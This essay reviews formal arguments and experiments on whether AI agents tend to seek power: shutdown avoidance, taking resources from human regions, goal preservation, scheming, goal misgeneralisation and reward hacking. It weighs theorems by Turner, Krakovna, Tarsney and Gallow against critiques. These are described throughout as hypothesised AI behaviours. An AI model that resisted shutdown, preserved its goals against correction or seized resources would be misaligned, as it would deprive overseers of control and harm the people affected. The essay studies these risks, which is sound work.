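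Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

For example, suppose humans live in a region whose bits are 101, and the agent cares only about a factory region whose bits are 000. The agent can get a utility of 1 using the factory alone, by burning one bit to flip another. It can get a utility of 3 by burning all three human bits to flip all three factory bits. It gains nothing from harming the humans as such, but their region contains the energy it needs.

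Caring a little about the human region isn't enough to protect it. A third theorem allows the agent's utility for the region to vary by some amount Δ, and every optimal plan still takes resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ. In the example the gain is 2. If the agent gets a bonus of 1.5 for leaving the region as it is, restraint is worth 2.5 and burning the bits is worth 3, so it burns them. With a bonus of 2.5, restraint is worth 3.5, so it leaves the region alone.

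Caring about a region can also lead the agent to interfere with it. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values 1s in the human region will set bits there to 1 or burn them for energy, and will leave at most one 0. People who liked the pattern 101 would lose it either way. An agent protects them if it values the same pattern they do strongly enough.

These theorems hold for every objective that meets their conditions, so no choice of orbit or probability distribution can weaken them. But they don't show how many objectives meet those conditions. Whether an AI system is indifferent to the places where people live depends on the system, and a developer who trains it to care about people is trying to prevent that indifference.

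The general theorems are also weaker than the example suggests. "Taking resources" from a region means performing at least one action there that produces something new, so installing a single solar panel in a desert would qualify. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips the whole region because it can get the same energy from every bit without using up any resources, and it has enough useful things to do with that energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the Earth resembles this case. They cite estimates that an average square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. There is far more energy elsewhere in space, but that gives the agent no reason to spare the Earth, since it can collect both. To show that the agent would leave the Earth alone, one would have to prove that it would lose more than it gained by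 taking the Earth's resources.

An agent could lose a lot by taking resources from people who can resist or have something to offer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade and cooperate when this is the most efficient way to get resources, and they think it's reasonable to expect this while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The theorems also don't apply if the agent would have no use for the extra resources.

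The model assumes that the agent knows the consequences of all its actions and finds the best plan, which no real system can do. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely, for instance by adding a state after which the agent's actions have no effect. Other agents appear only as part of the environment that the agent predicts. The separation into regions is also an idealisation, because what happens in one region can affect another without taking anything from it, as when a factory's smoke drifts over the houses next door.

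## Checking whether the result carries over to trained systems

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli cover systems that aren't optimal by asking whether changing a decision procedure's inputs can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

### Moving a choice by permuting parameters

A decision procedure takes a *parameter*, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. The procedure might be an exhaustive search for the best plan, or a whole training run that starts with a reward function and ends with a policy. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

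The proof uses the same counting argument as the one for optimal policies. If *m* members of an orbit favour A, the permutation turns them into *m* different members that favour B.

Often several permutations work. Suppose *n* do, and no two ever produce the same parameter, even from different starting points. Each then gives its own *m* parameters that favour B, so there are at least *n* × *m* in total. The ratio is at least *n* to 1, so ignoring ties, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 members of the orbit favour B. The permuted parameters must also be possible inputs to the procedure, which matters when we allow only some reward functions.

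Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible actions, which are up, down, left, right and jump. Let A contain only "down" and B the other four, and suppose the agent takes whichever first action has the highest reward. If that is down, swapping its reward with that of any other action makes the other action best. The four possible swaps each put the highest reward on a different action, so they produce four different reward functions. Reward functions that make another action best therefore outnumber those that make down best by at least four to one. When the five rewards are all different, 24 of the 120 ways to assign them make down best and 96 make another action best.

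The same ratio holds for a learner that tries out actions, estimates their rewards and settles on the one with the best estimate. This learner isn't optimal, because after a limited number of trials it may be wrong about which action is best. By contrast, a "stubborn" chooser that always goes down is not retargetable, because it makes the same choice under all 120 assignments.

The four-to-one ratio concerns actions, not their consequences, so we can't infer from it whether the player survives. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. For most parameters, a procedure that rewards first actions still avoids going down, and the player dies. A procedure that rewards what the player sees much later will usually go down, since staying alive leads to far more possible screens. The claim about power therefore requires retargetability over outcomes, which an algorithm must be fairly capable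 to have. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, is too weak to have it, and never learns to leave the game's first room, whatever rewards the designer attaches to the items. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks.

Trained systems do seem to be retargetable among tasks, but the theorem needs their response to shutdown to change with the task too. An assistant that will take on any task but accepts shutdown whichever task it has doesn't meet this condition, so counting tasks doesn't predict that it will resist shutdown. Whether developers can train such an assistant is a separate problem.

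### Agents that settle for good enough

A *satisficer* picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Such an agent can still tend to stay on. Take the six ways of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to shutdown, a cherry and an apple, with a threshold of 3. In the two assignments that give shutdown 0, only the fruits reach the threshold, so the agent stays on. In the other four, shutdown and one fruit both reach it, and the agent picks each half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than shutdown in two assignments and equally likely in four.

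Averaged over the six cases, the satisficer avoids shutdown with probability two-thirds. So do agents that maximise utility, minimise it, or ignore it and pick an outcome at random. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Such a rule treats shutdown like any other outcome, and shutdown is one of three outcomes.

This makes the theorem very general, but it also means the tendency isn't evidence that the agent is trying to survive. The tendency disappears if the rule treats shutdown specially. For example, with the same threshold, a satisficer that considers shutdown first and takes it whenever it is good enough shuts down in four cases out of six. So lowering an agent's ambitions doesn't make it accept shutdown, but changing how it chooses among acceptable options can.

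### Goals that fit the training data

Retargetability describes what would happen across many reward functions, but a developer trains a system with only one, and that training rules out many goals the system might otherwise have had. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines whether the tendency to avoid shutdown still holds for the remaining goals.

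They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are both in the set. When researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

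Now suppose the trained agent is in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutdown leads to a final state that gives its reward once, unlike Off in the hallway, which gives it at every step. If the agent carries on, it can reach other new states, including some it can visit repeatedly. None of these states came up in training, so swapping their rewards doesn't change the rewards the agent received during training, and the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one did.

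Suppose one of the new states is a room two steps away where the agent can stay for good, and the discount rate γ is 0.6. A visit on the next step counts as 1, and each further step of delay multiplies that by 0.6. Shutdown then counts as 1 visit, and the room as 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 1.5 visits. If the learned goal gives shutdown a reward of 10 and the room 2, shutdown is worth 10 and the room 3, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 2 and the room 15, so the agent carries on.

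The swap is certain to work only if the discounted number of visits is above 1. At γ = 0.4, the room counts as only 0.67 visits. With rewards of 8 for shutdown and 10 for the room, the agent prefers shutdown, which is worth 8 against 6.7 for the room. It still prefers shutdown after the swap, when the values are 10 and 5.3. More states pass the test when γ is higher. A room ten steps away passes only if γ is above about 0.82. If *n* states pass, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, again ignoring ties. With three rooms two steps away and a fourth ten steps away, that share is at least three-quarters at γ = 0.6 and at least four-fifths at γ = 0.9.

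The argument also requires that rewards are never negative, because an agent that gets a negative reward at every further step has a reason to finish, however patient it is. Suppose γ is 0.9, shutdown gives a reward of −1 once, and the room gives −0.5 per step. With discounting, staying in the room counts as 9 visits, for a total of −4.5, so the agent prefers shutdown. After the swap, shutdown gives −0.5 and the room −9, and the agent still prefers shutdown.

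Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. The proof also seems to need the assumption that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. Otherwise, a large reward in those states might mean that the best action was one the agent never took, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the data.

Two further assumptions matter more for real systems. The first is that training gives the agent a goal at all, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours or disfavours. Krakovna and Kramar simplify this goal to a reward function and assume the agent acts optimally for it in the new situation, which reintroduces the optimality assumption that Turner and Tadepalli removed. The second is that the learned goal is equally likely to be any goal in the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list both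 assumptions as simplifications and call for work on how likely they are to hold.

### What reward does to a network

The first of these assumptions depends on what reward does during training. In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the network so that the behaviour that led to it becomes more or less likely. This can happen without the network representing the reward. A robot rewarded for bringing coffee might come to pursue coffee, or might just acquire a habit of turning left at the junction.

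Turner has argued since 2022 that reward shapes a network but need not become its goal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore warn in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they treat it as a trained agent's goal. Their result applies to training only if permuting the rewards also changes what the trained agent does. They expect different rewards to produce different internal goals in highly capable agents, but they call this speculation. They compare it to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change that person's priorities.

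The writer Gwern disagrees with Turner, arguing in a reply to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model already has the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training could then strengthen any tendency to act on that concept.

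Part of this dispute doesn't affect Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, because the theorem allows the learned goal to differ from the training reward. But it doesn't cover a robot that has only learned to turn left.

### Whether a count of goals predicts what training finds

The assumption of a random draw has attracted more criticism. Thorstad points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them, so the permutations matter only if it could easily have had them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these two values would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations in which he is a criminal, without making him any more likely to be one.

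Krakovna and Kramar have a partial answer, because they permute only the values of states that training never reached, and the training data leave those values open. But a learner has *inductive biases*, tendencies to extend what it has learned in some ways and not others, so it doesn't set those values at random.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use arithmetic to show how much these biases matter. They are responding to an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there are more ways to be a schemer than to be honest, and training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't generalise.

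In one reported case, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers elsewhere, and one picked at random would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a new problem right. Yet the trained network generalised. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that are almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, but ordinary training does not produce such networks.

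This example counts directly against the random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's argument, because that draw also gives equal weight to everything that fits the training data. Turner agreed with the criticism and has called his own two papers on power-seeking irrelevant counting arguments. Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They doubt that AI systems will have a separate internal "slot" for a goal, and think talk of goals is just a way of summarising behaviour.

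Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training searches over settings of a network's weights, and many more settings implement a simple function than a complicated one. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so the arithmetic example doesn't refute it. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued in the discussion of the essay that a specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that names helpfulness. He also argued that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so training data couldn't distinguish between those goals. But he accepted that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out such scheming.

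These replies make counting workable in principle, but they require counting the possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the space of those settings well enough to do this. As with the simplicity prior, the forecast then depends on which goals are simple, in this case for a neural network.

A count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability has no definite value until we say how the chord is picked, because "random" alone doesn't specify a method. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside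 the circle.

Thorstad makes a similar point about shutdown. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem on optimal policies implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see how alike these states are and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this objection, but notes that accepting it means giving up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

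A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* defends counting arguments by saying that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space we might choose, unless we build in very specific information. The post's author replies that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Both agree that counts provide some evidence. I think this is about right for the few observers who know nothing about how a system was made.

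### Which goals training has favoured in experiments

Experiments can show how learners behave in situations their training left open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first.

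The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This lends some support to the assumption that training can give an agent a goal that carries over to new situations.

Agents tended to pursue objects that resembled their training goal, and shape generally mattered more than colour. This is evidence against a random draw in which every goal that fits the training data is equally likely. Under such a draw, an agent trained on red crosses would be as likely to prefer a black ring to a blue cross as the reverse. Goals from the first round of training also persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the rounds could significantly change what an agent ended up valuing.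 Brown and Young predicted much of this with a simple model based on the training history. The agents were tiny networks that process images, and that type of network is known to favour shape over colour, so this particular bias won't carry over to language models.

Language models can also come to rely on an unintended feature. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions arranged so that A was the correct answer. The rewards were accurate throughout, but the model learned to choose by position.

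Developers have some influence over such errors. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training to minimise the largest expected *regret*, the gap between what the agent gets and the best it could have got. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores the coin loses almost nothing on average, but its regret on that level is large. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur under the average-reward objective even when training comes close to the optimum, but not under the regret objective. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest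 expected regret.

What a model has learned before its last round of training also matters. In *emergent misalignment*, training a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on a much wider range of prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test prompts before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. The earlier activity would not predict this if training drew goals at random.

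*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct the misbehaviour almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A change that depends on such superficial features of the data may not be a change of goal.

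For shutdown, the most important bias is whether a system tends towards short-term or long-term goals. An agent that cares only about finishing its current task has a low discount rate in Krakovna and Kramar's model, so few new states pass their test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers several factors that could together lead an AI system to deceive people in pursuit of a long-term goal. Of these factors, its authors are most uncertain about misgeneralisation to such goals. They add that the same system might have harmless short-term goals in some deployments and longer-term ones in others.

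## Predicting what an agent with unknown goals will choose

Evidence about training can narrow down a system's likely goals without showing which of them it has. An observer may still want to predict which of two particular options the system will choose. Tarsney and Gallow both use probabilities to do this, and neither needs the per-step rewards of an MDP.

### Drawing a goal at random

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite *decision tree*. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a *lottery*. The agent compares two branches by the best lottery it could get from each.

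Tarsney represents the observer's ignorance as a probability distribution over utility functions. The distribution must be *symmetric*, so that swapping utilities among outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. It must also be *regular*, ruling out no region of possible utility functions, and *almost surely non-uniform*, giving probability zero to an agent that values all outcomes equally, because such an agent has no goals. The utilities needn't be independent or evenly spread.

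A kind of power counts as convergent only if the relevant condition below holds for every distribution that meets these conditions. It is *weakly* convergent if the random agent, given two branches, is at least as likely to take the more powerful one as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to take the more powerful branch, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent takes that branch with probability 1.

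### Four ways to have more power

Power, for Tarsney, is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. He compares ranges in four ways.

Under *inclusion*, a branch has more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose one door leads to a cherry and another to a choice between a cherry and an apple. An agent that prefers the apple takes the second door, and an agent that prefers the cherry picks a door at random. If ties between the fruits have probability zero, an agent with random preferences takes the second door three-quarters of the time.

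The general proof works the same way. No agent strictly prefers the smaller set, because the best lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one. For any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions. Regularity gives those functions a positive probability, so power as inclusion is strictly convergent.

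*Interiority* requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose one branch gives a cherry, an apple or shutdown with probability 1/3 each, and another lets the agent choose which of these gets probability 1/2, with the other two at 1/4 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three prefers the second branch, so this kind of power is absolutely convergent. Such an agent will also accept some risk to reach the second branch. If its utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, the branches are worth 5 and 6.25, so it would accept up to a 20% risk of the worst outcome.

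Both definitions compare the same outcomes on each side. *Permuted inclusion* lets us relabel outcomes first, much as Turner and colleagues do when one set of options contains a copy of another. Tarsney uses a choice like this one to show that permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent.

| Branch | Cherry | Apple | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, option A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
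| Down, option B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

An agent goes up if it prefers the cherry and down if it prefers the apple, and these preferences are equally likely. Going down offers option A, which is the "up" lottery with the cherry and apple swapped, and also option B. Option B doesn't make going down more likely, because it helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

*Permuted interiority* restores strict convergence by requiring the copy to lie inside the larger set, not on its edge. Suppose a fixed lottery gives a 60% chance of a cherry and 20% each for an apple and shutdown. For an agent with utilities of 10 for the cherry, 9 for the apple and 0 for shutdown, this lottery is worth 7.8. Exchanging the fruits gives a copy worth 7.4. Now suppose the agent can adjust the copy by adding 10 percentage points to any one outcome and taking 5 from each of the others. Adding them to the cherry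 raises the copy's value to 7.95, so the agent chooses it over the fixed lottery, even though the fixed lottery gives better odds of a cherry. Without agents like this one, which are nearly indifferent between the original lottery and its unadjusted copy, there would be a tie.

With some idealisation, these definitions cover several of Bostrom's examples. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion. Free information can't shrink the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney finds the case for money, energy and computing power more tenuous, since it depends on the assumption that these resources help with any end.

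Gallow complains that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is anything free, even birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they still have implications for behaviour, since an agent may run risks for the sake of power. His definitions also don't mention the agent's own ends, so an observer can apply them without knowing what those ends are. A more serious limitation, which he concedes, is that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. If taking one branch means giving something up, that branch no longer offers everything the other does, so inclusion and interiority don't rank the two.

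### Why no ranking by power is complete

Tarsney proves that no measure can score every situation and always predict the likelier choice. His example works for any number of outcomes. With four outcomes, the agent can take a branch where it removes an outcome of its choice and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the other branch, it raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the rest with probability 1/6.

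| Agent | Utilities | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Both types are compatible with symmetry, since any of the four outcomes could be the exceptional one. A distribution containing only one type would violate regularity, but adding a tiny probability of every other utility function fixes this and still leaves that type's choice almost certain. Whether a complete ranking puts one branch first or calls them equal, some permitted distribution contradicts it.

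Tarsney considers one natural measure, the highest probability the agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. In this example, both branches get the same score, about 0.65. An observer who used this measure would therefore predict an even split, even though almost every agent might choose the same branch. Turner and colleagues' POWER scores every state, but only after someone supplies a distribution over rewards.

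To predict this choice, we need to know how the agent's utilities are spread. The agent removes an outcome if the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest combined, and boosts one if they add up to less. Knowing the spread requires much less information than knowing what the agent wants, but Tarsney's three conditions don't provide it.

Near-absolute power is the exception. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so its set of lotteries contains every other set. Both agents in the table would get an expected utility of 1 from it. Expected utility changes continuously with the lotteries on offer, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive as absolute power.

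Some agents would not gamble for complete control. Suppose an attempt to take it succeeds with probability *q*, and failure leads to an outcome worth 0. If both milder branches are also available, the agent that is hard to please can get 1/2 without gambling, so it makes the attempt whenever *q* is above 1/2. The easily pleased agent can already get 1, so it has nothing to gain from the attempt. Tarsney therefore expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and seeking power requires sacrifices.

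Agents might also care about their own actions and dislike the act of seeking power, whatever its results. Tarsney thinks this would rule out absolute convergence, because a strong enough dislike could outweigh any advantage. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it, so a weaker tendency towards power could remain.

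### What random desires favour

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion, largely because he describes outcomes in more detail. For Tarsney, a cherry is the same outcome whichever door the agent used. Gallow lets Sia, his imagined superintelligent agent, care about the route too, so a cherry from the left door and a cherry from the right door are different worlds that Sia can value differently. He wants to allow for the possibility that Sia mainly wants to calculate digits of pi and might rather not interrupt its work to take over the Earth. But when outcomes include routes, a branch with more options no longer contains the other branch's outcomes, so Tarsney's argument from inclusion doesn't apply.

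Gallow assumes that the observer expects every world to satisfy Sia's desires equally well, thinks each world is as likely to exceed that expectation as to fall short of it by the same amount, and learns nothing about one world's value from another's. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two, however different they are (for example, gathering resources and gardening). When there are three or more acts, or when more choices will follow, Gallow finds three biases.

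Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages of many random numbers vary less than single numbers do. An act with a certain result is therefore more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. If the values of worlds are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an act's expected utility has standard deviation

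σ × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds it might bring about. This is σ for a certain result and about 0.71σ for a coin flip. Given one certain act and two different coin flips, Sia picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each coin flip just under 32% of the time. It isn't obvious what this implies for people. A world without humans might be more predictable, but an attempt to get rid of them might not be, because its result depends on how they respond.

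Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets Sia pick the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leads to a third. If the values Sia assigns to the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

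Finally, Sia favours acts that lead to more choices later. If it is offered a different prize on each of five days and can take only one, it passes up the first prize four times out of five, because the best is probably among the other four. Gallow shows that this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more later choices, so, other things being equal, a random Sia is more likely to play than not.

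Gallow thinks these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Likewise, Sia could be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to exterminate humanity. A future without humans might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents force it to make decisions.

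Tarsney answers that the exact probabilities in a sense don't matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's result gives a 50% chance if Sia has only two possible acts, one particular way of seizing power and one particular alternative. With a billion alternatives, seizing power could become very unlikely, unless many of them are also ways of seizing power. So the probability depends on how we divide what Sia can do into separate acts.

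It depends just as much on treating the values of worlds as independent. An agent that mainly wants cherries will value a cherry from either door almost equally. Tarsney's model, in which the route doesn't matter, fits that agent better, while Gallow's better fits an agent that cares a great deal about what it does along the way. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent a system is can't tell which model fits better by counting its desires.

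### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but some philosophers doubt even this one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon its goal without being instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has to take means to it.

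A critic in an online discussion of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. On the paper's account, she is never instrumentally irrational.

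The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that there won't be one unless she presses it. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this objection and answer that Marian will never fail at a goal she still has at the time of failing. According to the critic, this answer is mistaken because someone is irrational for neglecting a necessary means, not for failing later.

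Other participants put the dispute in terms of utility. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can make ten a day for two days, but could switch overnight to wanting cakes. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, it has no such reason to keep its present goal, and might do best to adopt one that is easy to satisfy. Southan denies that the argument assumes either kind of agent. He accepts that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and claims only that giving it up isn't irrational.

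Given that concession, the objection barely weakens a forecast. Gallow's agent judges the future by its present desires, so the bias he derives still holds for any agent that does the same. Whether a real system does this is an empirical question, which assuming that it is rational doesn't settle. One participant thought that current AI systems, to the extent that they care about things, seem to care in this way.

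### More resources compared with what?

Bostrom's argument also relies on the idea that acquiring resources *promotes* almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means to promote a goal. The obvious definition, making the goal more likely to be achieved, requires a baseline for comparison. The chance of success if the agent did nothing doesn't work as that baseline. Suppose a job applicant will get the post only by doing nothing. Doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than it would be if the applicant did nothing.

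Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. In his example, cooking and eating people rather than cooking and eating poison promotes almost any goal Brett might have. This should worry us only if Brett is likely to have just those two options.

The same goes for resources. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with extreme amounts of resources than with none, but an agent will rarely face that choice. An agent that acquired extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but many goals don't require that much. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

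Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand, counting another grain promotes it. Owning more things doesn't by itself promote a goal, unless the goal is about owning things.

Defenders can point to open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, where more hardware is always useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. Even when having more would help, pursuing an extreme amount is harder than pursuing a moderate amount and can fail in worse ways.

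Another possible answer is that the gum example ignores unlikely mishaps. An expected-utility maximiser values any increase in its chance of success, and a million dollars might raise that chance from 99% to 99.9% by covering such a mishap. However, a gain of less than one percentage point justifies only a small sacrifice or risk. The argument might therefore show that an agent with modest goals has a reason to acquire more resources, while giving only weak grounds to predict that it will.

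Tarsney's results already have the form Sharadin asks for, since they always compare one branch with another. They also show that a defender has to establish, in a particular case, that the agent's real alternatives leave it with much less control over the outcomes it cares about.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Even if an agent will pursue what helps it, it may not go so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that theorems about shutdown don't show that it would. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people can't easily stop an agent that is already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try in the first place. Turner and colleagues' unproved conjecture about accumulating resources would help explain that.

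Defenders can argue more directly from near-absolute power, because it concerns how much power an agent would want. But absolute power is hard to define, and Tarsney notes that it may be impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. For example, if outcomes record how the agent gained its position, an agent that has seized control can no longer bring about a future in which people kept control. This matters only to an agent that cares about such differences, such as one that values people's freedom.

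Thorstad also uses Dreamland, his large network of harmless states, to ask whether the threat is *durable*, meaning hard to fix. If most agents would go to Dreamland, developers could remove the danger by offering them Dreamland. Tarsney's symmetry condition has a similar problem. If an agent can choose any of 99 states in Dreamland or any of three rooms outside, and the values of all 102 are independent draws from one distribution, the agent goes to Dreamland about 97% of the time.

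A defender could reply that a robot rewarded for the weight on its tray would value every state in Dreamland at zero and so stay away. This is a good reason to doubt Dreamland would work as a safety measure, but it relies on knowing what the robot's objective is about.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permuted values matter only if the agent could easily have had them. He thinks the most natural reading of the theorems is that it could, which would mean that an agent that seeks shutdown is lucky and that developers who train many such agents should expect many to avoid shutdown. But Turner and colleagues' model includes no learning or training, so it can't show which other values the agent could easily have had.

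Tarsney argues that if most possible goals favour power, and aligning a system is hard, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained out the tendency to seek power. This version of the argument for risk doesn't require actual goals to be random, and Tarsney doesn't claim that they are. It partly answers Thorstad, since the permutations then serve only to identify what training has to overcome. But it depends on the premise that alignment is hard, which Tarsney considers unsettled.

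Thorstad doubts that premise in the strong form the argument needs, where agents give far too little weight to human disempowerment or care about something else so much that it outweighs this concern. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't threaten humanity. He uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as evidence that language models understand more than a literal instruction. When he asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

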